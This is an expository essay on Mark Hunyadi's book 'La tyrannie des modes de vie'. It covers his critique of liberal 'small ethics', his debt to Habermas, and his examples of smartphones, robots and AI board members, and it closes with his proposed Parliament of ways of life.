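# Mark Hunyadi's "La tyrannie des modes de vie" (2015) and its moral paradox

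## The author, the book and the liberal ethics it criticises

*La tyrannie des modes de vie. Sur le paradoxe moral de notre temps* ("The tyranny of ways of life: on the moral paradox of our time") is a short work of moral and social philosophy by Mark Hunyadi, published in 2015 by Le Bord de l'eau (Lormont). Hunyadi examines a mismatch in the public morality of liberal democracies. Laws, charters and committees protect individual rights in great detail, but no comparable body judges how technology and the economy change the way everyone has to live. Cátedra (Madrid) published a Spanish translation by Francisco González Fernández in the same year. It has 116 pages, according to Manuel de la Fuente's 2015 review, which shares the translation's title, *La tiranía de los modos de vida*. Hunyadi also set out the argument in several French essays between 2015 and 2019.

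Hunyadi is professor of moral, social and political philosophy at the Université catholique de Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium. *Les membres de l'ISP*, the membership list of UCLouvain's philosophy institute, includes him among the current professors. The Geneva foundation GESDA reports in *Mark Hunyadi* that he studied in Geneva, Paris and Frankfurt, worked for two years with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), took his doctorate at Geneva in 1995 and taught at Laval University in Quebec from 2004 to 2007. At UCLouvain he also belongs to Louvain Bionics, a research centre that combines robotics and medicine. His French translation of Habermas's *De l'éthique de la discussion* appeared in 1992. In two later books, from 2023 and 2024, he argues for a Universal Declaration of the Rights of the Human Mind, which the campaign Rise for the Mind presents as his idea in *Our Teams*.

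Hunyadi takes much of his vocabulary from Habermas. De la Fuente also names Habermas, together with the American philosopher John Rawls, as the source of the liberalism that Hunyadi wants to reconsider.

### The right and the good

Liberal political philosophy starts from the observation that people disagree about what makes a life worth living, even after honest discussion. One person wants a life of prayer, another wants to travel, and a third wants to build a company. Liberals respond by separating the right, which is what people owe one another, from the good, which is what is worth wanting in a life. The right includes keeping promises, refraining from violence and sharing common burdens fairly. Public rules settle what is right, while each person decides privately what is good, alone or with others who share a faith or a taste, provided they don't violate anyone else's rights.

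A state that respects this separation is "neutral" between conceptions of the good. Neutrality limits the reasons the state may give for what it does. It can still build roads and levy taxes, but it should not defend a law by claiming that religious lives are better than secular ones, or the reverse. This restraint is meant to prevent paternalism, in which an authority decides for people how they ought to live. Hunyadi (2017) acknowledges the achievement in *Un consensus*, where he calls equal respect for individuals an advance of civilisation and treats human rights as the common ground from which any discussion of norms now has to begin.

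Rawls built the separation into a thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will turn out rich or poor, talented or not, devout or indifferent to religion. Someone who does not know her own religion has no reason to favour one over the others, and she has a strong reason to choose principles that leave her free to practise whichever she turns out to have. Rawls later added that, for the principles to be stable, citizens with different worldviews should each be able to accept them for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus.

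Habermas arrives at a similar separation from a different starting point. In the essay *Les limites politiques de la philosophie sociale*, Hunyadi (2015) writes that Rawls's citizens reason about principles of justice out of context, and any one of them could do so alone, while Habermas begins with the unavoidable experience of reaching an understanding with someone about something. Habermas looks within that experience for the standards by which people could tell a legitimate norm from an illegitimate one.

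Habermas calls the two sides of the separation "ethical" and "moral", using both words in senses that differ from everyday usage. An ethical question is about what is good for me, or for us as a particular group with its own values and history. A moral question is about what is just, meaning what everyone involved could accept. Hunyadi uses personal pronouns to explain the step from ethical to moral questions. A person who asks what career would suit her can stay within the standpoint of "I". A religious community deciding how to keep its holidays can stay within a "we" that marks it off from outsiders. When two parties come into conflict, neither standpoint is enough, because a settlement without force or repression requires each of them to take the other's view into account. Each "I" has to address the other as "you", and from that exchange a wider "we" can form which in principle excludes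 nobody. The parties reach this kind of impartiality by talking to each other, not by adopting the detachment of a neutral spectator.

Habermas's example is abortion. Its opponents and defenders hold different views of the good, rooted in different understandings of human life, and he doubts that argument will bring them to share one. A state that imposed either view would be repressing the other. He proposes that the two sides stop asking which view is true and ask the more abstract question of which rules would let them live together justly. In practice, the law permits abortion and forces nobody to have one. Hunyadi points out that this solution burdens the two sides unequally, because opponents have to tolerate a practice they deeply condemn, while defenders have to tolerate only an opinion.

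The example also shows a difficulty in the method. Someone who believes that a fetus has a right to life will say that abortion wrongs a third party, and so the dispute was moral from the start. Someone has to classify a question as ethical before it can be left to private judgement, and the parties may disagree about that classification too. Habermas later made the boundary less sharp. In *L'Avenir de la nature humaine*, a book on genetic engineering that appeared in French in 2002, he argued that the community of free and equal persons remains embedded in concrete, historical forms of life. Hunyadi concludes in a footnote that even the conditions of impartiality rest on a prior ethical understanding of ourselves as free and equal people who author our own lives.

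Habermas took a similar approach to religion in public debate but tried to spread the burden more evenly. Religious citizens who accept the constitutional state should try to put their convictions into terms that others can weigh. Secular citizens should be ready to learn from them, because both owe each other reasons for their political positions. The aim is again to find rules under which people with different views of the good can cooperate, without making it a public question which view is better.

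### System, lifeworld and behavioural expectations

Hunyadi's two most important terms, "system" and "behavioural expectations", come from Habermas's theory of society. Habermas belonged to the Frankfurt School, a tradition of German social thought whose thinkers look for "social pathologies", the ways a society damages its members' lives. Unfair distribution is only one of these. The sociologist Max Weber had described modern history as a process of rationalisation, in which calculation and efficient organisation spread through one area of life after another. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, of the School's first generation, concluded that nothing restrained this process. Habermas thought they had seen only half of it, because he held that society reproduces itself on two levels, each of which can become more rational in a different sense.

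One level is the system, which comprises the economy, public administration and technical development. Its processes are anonymous, do not depend on the agreement of the people who take part in them, and follow the logic of finding efficient means to given ends. When interest rates rise, for instance, thousands of households put off buying a home, although nobody has persuaded them that they ought to. Money coordinates what they do, as official power coordinates behaviour within an administration.

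The other level is the lifeworld (*Lebenswelt*), the stock of shared and mostly unquestioned knowledge that people draw on whenever they talk to one another. Here people coordinate by giving reasons. According to Habermas, anyone who makes a statement also claims, usually implicitly, that it is valid and that she could defend it. A colleague who complains, "You should have told me," is claiming that there was a duty to tell her. Most of the time the listener shares this assumption and apologises. If he asks why he should have told her, she has to give a reason, which he can accept or dispute. Hunyadi quotes an interview in which Habermas says he was always convinced that everyday communication contains a kind of pressure to give reasons, and that this conviction set the direction of his research.

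That pressure allows the lifeworld to become more rational over time. As people challenge and defend what they say, they learn to distinguish claims about facts, claims about norms and expressions of personal feeling, and to test each in its own way. Customs they once followed out of habit now have to be justified by argument. Habermas wanted to protect this progress from the system. He spoke of a "colonisation of the lifeworld" when money and administrative power take over areas of life that depend on mutual understanding, as might happen if a school treated its pupils purely as customers. His political remedy was public debate among citizens, which would shape legislation that keeps markets and bureaucracies within democratic limits.

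In this theory, behavioural expectations (*attentes de comportement*) are the norms of interaction between people. A norm lets each of us expect the same of the other, for example that we keep our appointments or leave each other's letters unopened. Such an expectation is legitimate when everyone it binds could recognise it for good reasons in a discussion free from coercion. Habermas devotes much of his moral and political philosophy to working out the conditions for such discussions. Hunyadi keeps the phrase but uses it mainly for demands that the system makes on people without anyone having justified them, and he criticises Habermas for overlooking these demands by centring his theory on conversation.

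### What an ethics committee checks

Most people encounter liberal ethics in practice as a consent form, a privacy notice or a committee's approval. Hunyadi observes that ethics has never been as present as it is today, and he lists the commissions, charters, declarations, regulations and advisory councils devoted to it. He describes them as aimed at preventing discrimination and harm to persons and at protecting personal data. Committees that review research on human beings also check consent, which the Nuremberg Code made a requirement in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors.

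If an employer wanted to try out a wristband that records how well its staff sleep and how stressed they are, an ethics committee would ask whether each employee had agreed to take part, understood the trial and could withdraw without penalty. It would also ask whether the device was safe, who could read the data, how long the company would keep them, and whether the scores put any group at a disadvantage, such as pregnant women or people with a chronic illness. Satisfactory answers would give the committee good grounds to approve the trial. Habermas would call nearly all of these questions moral. Ethics committees seldom ask what he would call an ethical question, such as whether a working life under constant measurement is a good life.

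In *Comment le libéralisme produit le paternalisme*, Hunyadi (2019) says that European legislation follows a similar pattern. He cites the conventions on bioethics, the rules on robotics and the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. In each case, he argues, the Union prepares to go along with a development and to protect individuals as it unfolds. It considers the harm done to persons, but not whether the development is desirable in itself. Hunyadi calls this ethics of individual rights and freedoms "small ethics" (*petite éthique*). "Small" refers to its scope, not its importance, because it is concerned with protecting individuals and never with the general course of the world.

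He knows the work of ethics committees first-hand. GESDA lists him as a member of the ethics committee of the telecommunications company Orange and of a joint committee of four French public institutes for research on agriculture, development and the sea. His objection concerns what falls outside the committees' job, so it is compatible with thinking that they do that job competently. In the example of the wristband, one company's trial may harm nobody. But if most large employers adopt the device, each with its own committee's approval and its staff's consent, an applicant with no sleep record may find it hard to get work. Each decision respects the rights of the people involved, but no committee has the task of considering the combined result.

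Liberal ethics has a clear answer when a new technology injures someone, deceives someone or takes someone's data without permission. Hunyadi asks who should judge a development that does none of these things and wrongs no individual, but changes everyone's life. Axel Honneth, Habermas's best-known student, allowed for such cases when he wrote that societies can fail in ways other than by violating universally valid principles of justice, a remark Hunyadi quotes with approval. The Spanish writer Almazán Gómez connects Hunyadi's paradox with the question of what world people really want, which he thinks they now find almost impossible to raise.

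## The 2015 argument: rights are protected while ways of life are imposed

### Expectations that nobody agreed to

Hunyadi calls what falls outside the committees' job a "way of life" (*mode de vie*), and he uses the term in a technical sense. On page 47 of the Spanish edition, quoted in De la Fuente's *La tiranía de los modos de vida*, he defines ways of life as the behavioural expectations that the system lastingly imposes on individuals and groups, whatever they want. On page 48 he defines a way of life slightly differently, as the set of practices that produce such expectations, and says that people conform to them in order to become part of society. His later essays keep to the first definition.

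In the essay that the French review *Esprit* published in August 2015, Hunyadi's first example of an imposed way of life is having a job. Nobody signs a contract agreeing that adults must work, yet a person without a job has trouble renting a flat, building up a pension or answering a stranger who asks what she does. Hunyadi then discusses the need to navigate computers and automated services, and the pressure to quantify everything. He describes this pressure with the legal scholar Alain Supiot's phrase "governance by numbers", meaning that calculation replaces judgement. A head teacher who knows that her school is good may still have to prove it with a percentage.

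Hunyadi emphasizes the example of evaluation most. He writes that over two decades it spread through the world of work and harmed workers in the most private parts of their lives. By 2017 he finds it in every area of life, with people taking turns evaluating and being evaluated. He makes a related remark on page 49 of the book, that our existence increasingly takes the form of a curriculum vitae.

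Hunyadi calls these expectations asymmetrical, unilateral and anonymous. He doesn't define the three words separately, but the contrast with Habermas makes them clear. If two colleagues agree to answer each other's messages within a day, each can hold the other to it and ask for a reason. But a woman who applies for a job through an online portal has to meet its requirements and can demand nothing comparable in return (asymmetrical). Others set the terms without her (unilateral). If she asks the recruiter why she must list her last five salaries, he may answer that he didn't design the form and can't change it (anonymous).

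Not every expectation that technology creates fits this description. In a later book, *Déclaration universelle des droits de l’esprit humain*, Hunyadi discusses instant messaging, where people take silence as an insult and a late answer as an offence. He rightly calls the resulting expectations "reciprocal", since friends hold each other to them. Nobody consulted these friends about the pace of messaging, but they keep it up themselves, so the three adjectives suit the origin of an expectation better than its enforcement.

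### Behaviour, lifestyle and habitus

In his 2019 essay, Hunyadi describes what society expects people to do, whether or not they do it. He sets aside actual behaviour, which a sociologist might study by counting how many people shop online, drive south in summer or buy flat-pack furniture. A survey showing that a fifth of pensioners never go online would therefore not refute him. It would even support him if those pensioners had to ask their children to book their medical appointments.

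A lifestyle (*style de vie*) is a personal choice to step back from some of these expectations. Hunyadi's examples on page 49 are refusing to use a car, living frugally for ecological reasons, and eating slow food. The expectations still apply to everyone, including those who choose not to meet them.

The third contrast is with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word *habitus* for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing and social position, such as a way of speaking or a feeling for which restaurants are "not for us". According to Hunyadi (pp. 46–47), Bourdieu explains how people absorb patterns of behaviour from society. Hunyadi looks at the external demands that people must meet to be admitted to social life. A person can face such a demand without having the habitus to meet it. For example, a man of eighty who grew up without computers has no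 habitus for filling in online forms, but his tax office may still expect him to do so.

Hunyadi defines social integration as the ability to respond adequately to such expectations. He calls the way of life the "lived face" of the system, meaning the part that people experience directly. For example, most people encounter the economy through demands such as having to explain a gap in their CV.

### The criticism of Habermas and Honneth

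The *Esprit* essay uses this concept to criticize Hunyadi's own teachers in critical theory. Hunyadi gives the name "pronominal idealism" to Habermas's approach, which moves from "I" to an inclusive "we". It is pronominal because it treats social life as relations between persons, and idealist because it strips those relations of everything that does not come from the persons themselves. Once Habermas has worked out when people's expectations of one another are legitimate, the critic's only remaining task is to defend the conditions for that kind of exchange.

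Honneth replaced communication with recognition, people's need for others to acknowledge them, and he describes social life as essentially a struggle for it. Hunyadi thinks this widens the theory without fixing its fault. Suppose a hospital starts scoring its nurses every week. Honneth could object that with these scores the hospital fails to recognise what a good nurse does, and Habermas that an administrative procedure has replaced conversation among colleagues. The hospital could answer both objections by designing fairer scores and discussing them with the staff, but that would leave open whether a working life under weekly scoring is a good one.

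Hunyadi finds Habermas's diagnosis of a "colonisation of the lifeworld" too narrow because it covers only areas of life that depend on mutual understanding. Ways of life also govern work, consumption and the handling of objects, which people never coordinated mainly through conversation. In Hunyadi's view, the system's expectations reach the whole of social experience. He grants that Habermas saw the friction between system and lifeworld and wanted democratic law to contain it. But containment only protects people's freedom to lead their own lives, without helping them redirect a common way of life towards one they would think good. Hunyadi compares Habermas to a doctor who treats a patient's headaches while the whole body is failing.

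This is somewhat unfair to Habermas. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he includes "ethical-political" questions, about how the members of a community want to live together, among those that citizens debate when they make laws. His theory therefore has a place for Hunyadi's question but gives it a weaker standing, because only answers about justice can be put forward as valid for everyone, and Hunyadi's complaint still holds on that point.

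### How the paradox arises

To illustrate the book's argument, suppose a bank lets customers approve payments with a smartphone, a railway sells tickets through an app, and a school sends notices to parents the same way.

Because liberal ethics leaves each person to judge what a good life is, no official may oppose the bank's service on the grounds that life lived through a screen is worse. Public judgement is then limited to whether the app wrongs any individual, for instance by being insecure or by shutting out blind customers.

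The bank's app passes this examination, and the railway's and the school's apps each pass it separately. Hunyadi (2015) writes in *Le défi politique du posthumanisme* that nobody has the authority or the duty to say whether the general use of such products is desirable. Ethicists have similarly divided their work into separate fields. In *Los modos de vida y la paradoja de la ética contemporánea*, Almazán Gómez reproduces a long list of these fields from page 35 of the book, from bioethics and business ethics to the ethics of tourism, games and hospitality in old people's homes. He adds that a medical ethicist can define and defend the rights of patients and doctors but has little room to question the medical system in which they meet.

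A few years later the bank closes its branches, the railway closes its ticket offices and the school stops printing letters. A resident of the town now needs a smartphone to lead an ordinary life. No one has wronged her, but no one asked her or her neighbours whether they wanted to live in a town like this. Hunyadi writes on pages 103–104 that people allow these changes for fear of restricting the freedom to do business, trade, research and sell, and that the accumulated effects impose a way of life they can no longer escape. In 2019 he calls the result a "super-paternalism". Liberals wanted to stop anyone deciding how others should live, but they ended up with a common way of life that nobody had decided on.

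The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), which recounts how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers took the car or the plane whenever that was more convenient, and no one asked them whether they would pay something to keep a railway for bad weather. Kahn stated the problem without giving up the liberal assumption that people's own preferences are what count. His example also shows a gap in Hunyadi's argument, because people might have accepted an overall result that nobody intended. Many residents of the smartphone town may be delighted. Hunyadi can fairly say that no one asked them, but he cannot infer what they would have answered. In the posthumanism essay he says only that the world in preparation is "perhaps" ethically detestable.

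### Refusing a smartphone

In his 2017 article, Hunyadi answers the obvious liberal objection that anyone who dislikes this way of life can decline it. He grants that people can always live frugally, refuse to buy a smartphone, or do without a personal computer, but says this changes nothing about the expectations that continue to weigh on people. He considers such conduct politically insignificant, though it may be morally heroic.

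The woman in the smartphone town who refuses to own one keeps all her rights, but she has to travel to the next town to see a bank clerk and borrow her neighbour's phone to buy a train ticket, and she misses the notice about the school trip. Her refusal has no effect on the bank, which has already closed the branch. Almazán Gómez notes that people who renounce a dominant way of life risk social exclusion, and that economic and legal pressures make it almost impossible to live outside the market and the state. Hunyadi writes, on page 49, that gestures like hers confirm the hold of the expectations more than they contest it. He may mean that the difficulty of refusing shows how strong the expectations are.

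But if thousands of separate purchases can create a way of life, perhaps thousands of separate refusals could undo it. Hunyadi answers that even a consumer boycott cannot significantly slow the system, but he offers no evidence. A better answer would be that buying a smartphone benefits the buyer at once, while refusing one helps only if many others refuse too, so purchases add up without coordination and refusals do not. This would support his conclusion that only a common institution can redirect ways of life, but it would not hold everywhere. Vegetarians began as a scattered minority who privately refused meat, and today many hosts and most airlines expect to provide a meal without it. Almazán Gómez makes a similar point by drawing on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, for whom new social meanings start in the imagination of individuals and can later become dominant.

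### Does small ethics only stay silent, or does it help?

Hunyadi makes two claims about small ethics, and they need different evidence. The weaker is that people who reason only about rights and harms have nothing to say about ways of life. The stronger is that reasoning this way helps ways of life spread.

The weaker claim follows almost directly from how Hunyadi defines small ethics. If each expectation can become established without violating anyone's freedoms, a check for violations will not detect it. One difficulty is that in 2018 the French national ethics committee opened a public consultation on bioethics under the question "What world do we want for tomorrow?", which is the question Hunyadi says ethics committees cannot handle. In *La bioéthique n'a pas l'éthique qu'elle mérite*, Hunyadi (2018) calls it an excellent question but says that bioethics, as it stands, has no means of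 answering it. Even if a committee did find an answer, he adds, legislators could not turn it into law. The obstacle he describes there is therefore mainly that raising the question has no effect, rather than that committees never raise it.

The other difficulty comes from his own proposals. In *L'idée d'un droit à un avenir ouvert*, Hunyadi (2020) recommends a ban on extracting personal data for commercial purposes, which would reduce the pressure websites put on users to act quickly. He says legislators could pass the ban within the present constitutional framework, in the name of individual rights. Rights can therefore change a way of life when the expectation depends on something a court could treat as an infringement. But they cannot supply the reason that interests Hunyadi most, which is that this is a bad way for people to live.

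Hunyadi also makes the stronger, causal claim that small ethics "contributes massively" to the spread of ways of life. He describes two mechanisms. The first is the bar on public judgement, which keeps officials from objecting to any development that violates no rights. He calls the second "ethical laundering" (*blanchiment éthique*), by analogy with money laundering. A company submits a product to an ethics committee, the committee confirms that it respects privacy and consent, and the product emerges free of suspicion, although nobody has examined whether it is desirable. On page 56, he asks whether anyone can seriously believe that the system sets up these committees in order to be criticised. He says the system expects them to make it impossible to criticise.

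He later applied the charge to the General Data Protection Regulation. He argues in the *Déclaration* that by regulating the mass extraction of data, the European Union approves the business model that depends on it. The same book contains a satirical sketch of a manager whose firm wants a charter of digital ethics. The manager copies another company's charter. Its drafters had copied the European Union, whose officials had borrowed their principles from medical ethics. If charters come about like this, a company can acquire an ethical reputation without anyone having thought about the technology.

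Almazán Gómez gives four examples of laundering: bioethicists who could not curb the growing artificiality of life, technology assessment committees that could not slow technical development, workplace committees complicit in exploitation, and environmental ethics committees that failed to halt the ecological crisis. Except for the workplace committees, these are cases of failure, which support the claim that small ethics is powerless but don't show that it contributes to the harm.

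To show that small ethics spreads ways of life, one would have to know what would have happened without it. Researchers could test whether products launched with ethical approval are adopted faster or meet weaker opposition than similar products launched without it. They could search parliamentary and company records for moments when someone used a committee's verdict to end a wider discussion. They could also test whether people who learn that a committee has approved a device become less inclined to ask whether they want it around. Such research might instead find that some innovations would spread faster without committees, since committees also delay and stop projects. Hunyadi has not attempted this kind of research. In the posthumanism essay, he says that the growing acceptance of posthumanist ideas would deserve an empirical study of their backers and channels, but that he is offering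 philosophical reflection instead.

He nevertheless ranks small ethics as the most important immaterial factor in the material reproduction of our societies. That is a very large claim, and his own book contains a rival explanation. On pages 69–70 he writes that the system wins people over by following their inclinations, adding to their comfort and exploiting their fascination with technology. People may simply buy smartphones because they like them. Smartphones and digital payment also spread very quickly in China, where individual rights constrain the state far less than in Europe. And the expectation that adults earn their living by working is much older than any ethics committee. Hunyadi could answer that small ethics includes the freedom to trade and innovate, which is also older than the committees, and in 2019 he does give that freedom a central place. But then commercial freedom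 is the main cause, and ethical laundering seems to contribute little.

### Neither a plot nor a compulsion

On page 49, in a passage that de la Fuente quotes, Hunyadi says that ways of life arise by emergence, through accumulated effects that nobody in particular aimed at. He rejects a conspiratorial reading of the claim that the system "expects" its committees to protect it. The posthumanism essay explains emergence more fully, using the spread of robots as an example. Emergence differs from planning because no one set out to build the whole, and from chance because each step is deliberate and the steps push in the same direction. People grow used to each change, and by the time they notice the whole, it is an accomplished fact. Hunyadi writes that every purchase of a technological object counts as tacit consent to a project that belonged to no one.

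Laundering can work in the same way. A firm may set up a committee to reassure its customers, and the members may join because they want to prevent harm. Wider criticism can then fade without anyone intending it. Emergence does not mean, however, that everyone contributes equally or innocently. Almazán Gómez mentions neoliberalism, which transformed ways of life and which many trace to the successful efforts of a fairly small group. Hunyadi wrote in 2019 that the giant digital companies shape humanity's future more decisively than any paternalist policy could have. Their managers may not have planned the smartphone town, but they knew much more than its residents about where it was heading.

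The charge of determinism is harder for him to rebut because he writes of "tyranny" and says that no one escapes ways of life. In 2019 he answers that an expectation is not a causal determination. Hunyadi holds that the system determines the expectations, but individuals can still disappoint them, as the woman without a smartphone does. On this reading, everyone is subject to the expectation, but anyone can refuse to meet it and accept the consequences. The system as a whole can also change. Hunyadi writes in 2020 that digital technology's hold on society is not implacable like a natural law. He compares it to the laws of the market, which people made and can remake.

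## Robots as the main example, and the proposed Parliament of ways of life

Robots are Hunyadi's longest example of the paradox. He presents this example in his essay on posthumanism, published in the French review *Études* in March 2015, and it leads him to his one practical proposal, a political institution he calls a Parliament of ways of life.

### From seat-belt alarms to a company board

Hunyadi begins with machines that few people would call robots. Callers follow recorded instructions, drivers fasten their seat belts to stop a beeping, and customers at a cash machine follow the steps on the screen. People picked up these habits quickly, but in each case they obey a machine. Robot vacuum cleaners go further by cleaning the flat while the owner is out. Hunyadi then turns to androids, which forecasters expect will soon keep old people company, look after children, fight wars, guard prisons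 and drive cars, and later monitor their owners' sleep, mood and diet. Software may select job applicants by their CVs or sit on company boards. He adds that people may one day marry their robots.

Hunyadi defines a way of life as a set of imposed expectations, and some of these examples fit that definition better than others. Someone reporting a power cut has to answer the recorded voice, and a job applicant has to write a CV that the software can read, but marrying a robot is voluntary.

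In a footnote Hunyadi insists that his examples are real, and he quotes a May 2014 report in *Le Figaro* that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, had put a program called VITAL on its board, with a vote like the human members. The law professor Möslein (2017) recalls similar reports that VITAL could vote on whether the firm invested in a company. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, described a smaller role in a 2017 interview, reposted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He says that the board treated VITAL as a member "with observer status" and agreed to make no investment without its corroboration. He also credits the program with saving the fund from bankruptcy. But Kahn (2019) reports in *Learning to love the bot* that by September 2019 the firm no longer used VITAL, and few companies had followed the firm's example.

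VITAL could therefore block an investment, but it was never a director in the ordinary sense, and Hunyadi took a publicity claim at face value. A closer match came in October 2025, when Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a program called SKAI had become an independent board member with voting rights. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reports that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial decisions, and the fund's web page *Board of Directors* lists it alongside the human members. This is an example of machines gaining authority rather than of a way of life, because a program on a board does not by itself require anything of ordinary people.

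### Why a vacuum cleaner is not neutral

Hunyadi considers no thesis more false or more harmful than the common view that tools are morally neutral and only their use is good or bad. He relies on Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who described modern technology as a system. According to Hunyadi, Ellul showed that a tool always belongs to such a system, which shapes the people in it and obliges them to share its underlying norms and values. Hunyadi doesn't say which values come with a vacuum cleaner. One might be efficiency, since the device appeals most to people who already consider time spent cleaning wasted.

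Hunyadi takes the rest of his argument from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt used "labour" for activities that people must keep repeating because nature undoes their results. Dust settles again, food spoils and clothes wear out. Hunyadi calls these activities chores and thinks they are part of how people are connected to their immediate surroundings. He asks the reader to imagine that robots did all the housework. People would no longer have to struggle against wear, dirt and decay, and in his view they would lose contact with a world they no longer really inhabited. He describes them as *hors-sol*, a word for plants grown without soil, floating comfortably above a world without substance or taste. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner intends nothing bad, but the device is already a first step towards this kind of life.

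This is a good argument that the vacuum cleaner is not neutral, but a weaker one that it does harm. A device can change someone's relation to her surroundings for the better. A woman with a bad back, for example, may feel more at home in a flat she can keep clean. Hunyadi would have to show that people without chores lose something they could not get from cooking, gardening or repairing a bicycle, and he doesn't try.

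Hunyadi says he is not praising chores, and he grants that people have always found someone more dependent than themselves to do them. This concession damages his case. For centuries, many people have lived without chores because they had servants or left the housework to their wives. If this cut them off from the world, the robot did not create the problem. If it didn't, he needs to explain why a robot would affect people differently from a servant.

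Arendt supports Hunyadi only in part. She thought life would lose some of its vitality if people removed all the effort of labour, but she ranked labour below making lasting things and taking part in public life. She also feared that people freed from labour would no longer know any higher activity worth being free for. For her, much would depend on what a robot's owner did with the time it saved.

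The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described a different drawback in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Household appliances saved American housewives much less time than one might expect, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. Once most families own a washing machine, an office worker has to wear a fresh shirt every day. That is a behavioural expectation in exactly Hunyadi's sense, and it would have given him a better argument against neutrality. Cowan's finding also counts against his prediction, because the machines left people with plenty of chores.

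Care robots are a stronger example than vacuum cleaners. Hunyadi describes a society that abandons its old people, children and sick to machines because nobody has time for them. They would lose the company of other people, and a reader can see the harm in that without accepting what he says about vacuum cleaners.

### Who may ask whether robots are desirable?

Suppose a nursing home wants a robot that lifts residents out of bed and talks to them at night. Like the bank's app, the robot can pass every check on safety, privacy and consent. The robots in the next hundred homes can pass too, without anyone having the job of asking whether people want to grow old among machines. Hunyadi writes on page 27 of his book that we look at technical actions only through the lens of risk, a passage de la Fuente quotes in *La tiranía de los modos de vida*.

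Two years later the European Parliament adopted, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, a resolution on robots that partly confirms this. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the members make several points that belong to small ethics. They start with civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes damage. They want robots assessed for their effects on safety, health, freedom, privacy, dignity and non-discrimination, and they say more than once that they do not want to stifle innovation.

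But the members went further than one would expect from Hunyadi's account. They wanted robots to complement human abilities rather than replace them, and they warned that children, old people and people with disabilities might become emotionally attached to machines. They also asked for a structured public dialogue on the consequences of robotics and for a European agency to monitor it. In the debate the day before the vote (European Parliament, 2017), the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, said many citizens were very worried and called for a debate on a universal income in case work became scarce.

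Some national bodies have a similar remit. The French parliament has an office for assessing scientific and technological choices, OPECST, with members from both chambers. It held a public hearing on robots, published as *Les robots et la loi*, and discussed the conclusions in March 2016. In a text on robots, TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, discusses a film about a humanoid robot and asks whether the machine's "calculated perfection" is really desirable. So Hunyadi exaggerates when he writes that the question falls within nobody's competence. These bodies can ask it, but they have little power to act on the answer, since the resolution only made recommendations to the European Commission and the French and Swiss bodies only advise.

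Hunyadi writes that robotics engineers accept the society that results from their work, but that nobody asked the ordinary people who have to live in it. Pollsters did ask them about some parts of it. According to Robohub, a 2012 survey in the European Union found outright opposition to robots that take care of people, and respondents said they would feel very uncomfortable if a robot looked after their children or elderly parents. Yet Social Europe reports that the Union's research programme supports projects on robots in care, in addition to contributing €1.3 billion to a partnership on artificial intelligence, data and robotics. This is better evidence for Hunyadi than his own statement that nobody asked, because people gave an answer and it made little visible difference.

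Other surveys are more favourable to robots. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* surveyed 1,092 Europeans about care robots, and most had a fairly positive view, according to the European Commission. Robotics and Innovation's *Paranoid about androids* describes a citizen consultation in which participants found robots more acceptable as carers for old people than for children, though they generally felt that robots could never replace human interaction. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60% of Europeans view robots and artificial intelligence at work positively. The questions differ too much to establish a trend. Even if opinion has warmed since 2012, the polls don't show whether people have grown used to robots, as Hunyadi could say, or have found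 out what robots are good for, as a liberal could say.

Hunyadi speaks only of tacit consent because he rejects the claim, which manufacturers might make, that people who buy a robot are saying they want a society full of robots. A man who buys a robot vacuum cleaner chooses a clean floor at a certain price. Whether he will one day live in a society full of robots depends on millions of other purchases, and no shop lets him accept or refuse that society. The manufacturer still counts the sale as demand and develops the next model.

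John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume answered that a poor man who cannot afford to leave has not freely consented. Hunyadi's buyer is in a similar position in the robot society, although he could easily have done without the vacuum cleaner. We can infer from his purchase that he wanted the device, but almost nothing about the world he would like to live in.

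### Posthumanism as a symptom

Posthumanists want to improve human beings by combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Some hope to defeat death. Hunyadi distinguishes this project from the older humanist belief in human perfectibility, which relied on education. Posthumanists want to build human capacities from outside, as an engineer would.

Hunyadi is more interested in how the posthumanists' project came to sound plausible than in whether they are right. He argues that they express in pure form the values people already live by. Someone who lets a watch score her sleep and an employer score her work has already accepted that a person is something to measure and improve. A posthumanist who offers her a memory implant only carries this idea further. Hunyadi thinks posthumanists benefit because people gradually get used to machines and because research is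 divided into specialities, with each laboratory contributing its own small step.

Hunyadi adds that the posthumanist project suits the market, because companies can patent living matter once biologists have broken it down into elementary components. It also suits a politics that avoids responsibility for living conditions, because posthumanists propose to change human nature rather than the conditions people live in. If nurses are exhausted, for example, one can hire more of them or look for a drug that lets them manage on less sleep. Hunyadi regards preferring solutions like the drug as a political choice, even though it looks purely technical.

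Some of Hunyadi's best evidence is in a footnote quoting the Transhumanist Declaration of 1999, which claims that people who wish to use technology to extend their physical, mental and reproductive capacities have a moral right to do so. Because the Declaration uses the language of individual rights, small ethics has no grounds for objecting to the transhumanist project as a whole.

Hunyadi's claim that posthumanism is a symptom is still hard to test. People longed for immortality thousands of years before automation, and he gives no evidence that those who are used to automation are more open to implants. But the claim explains his strategy, because if posthumanism is only a symptom, refuting its arguments one by one will leave the cause untouched. He writes that the enemy is the lack of reflection as our ways of life develop, and he wants an institution that would make people reflect on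 them together.

### The Parliament of ways of life

Hunyadi proposes creating this institution "at the European level, for example". Its members would look at ways of life as a whole, whereas existing committees examine one product or profession at a time, and they would form a common will about which ways of life to encourage. On page 96 of the book, he describes it as a place to work out common action that can take back the ways of life that escape and imprison us. He wants it to redirect systems that are now left to themselves, as well as debate them.

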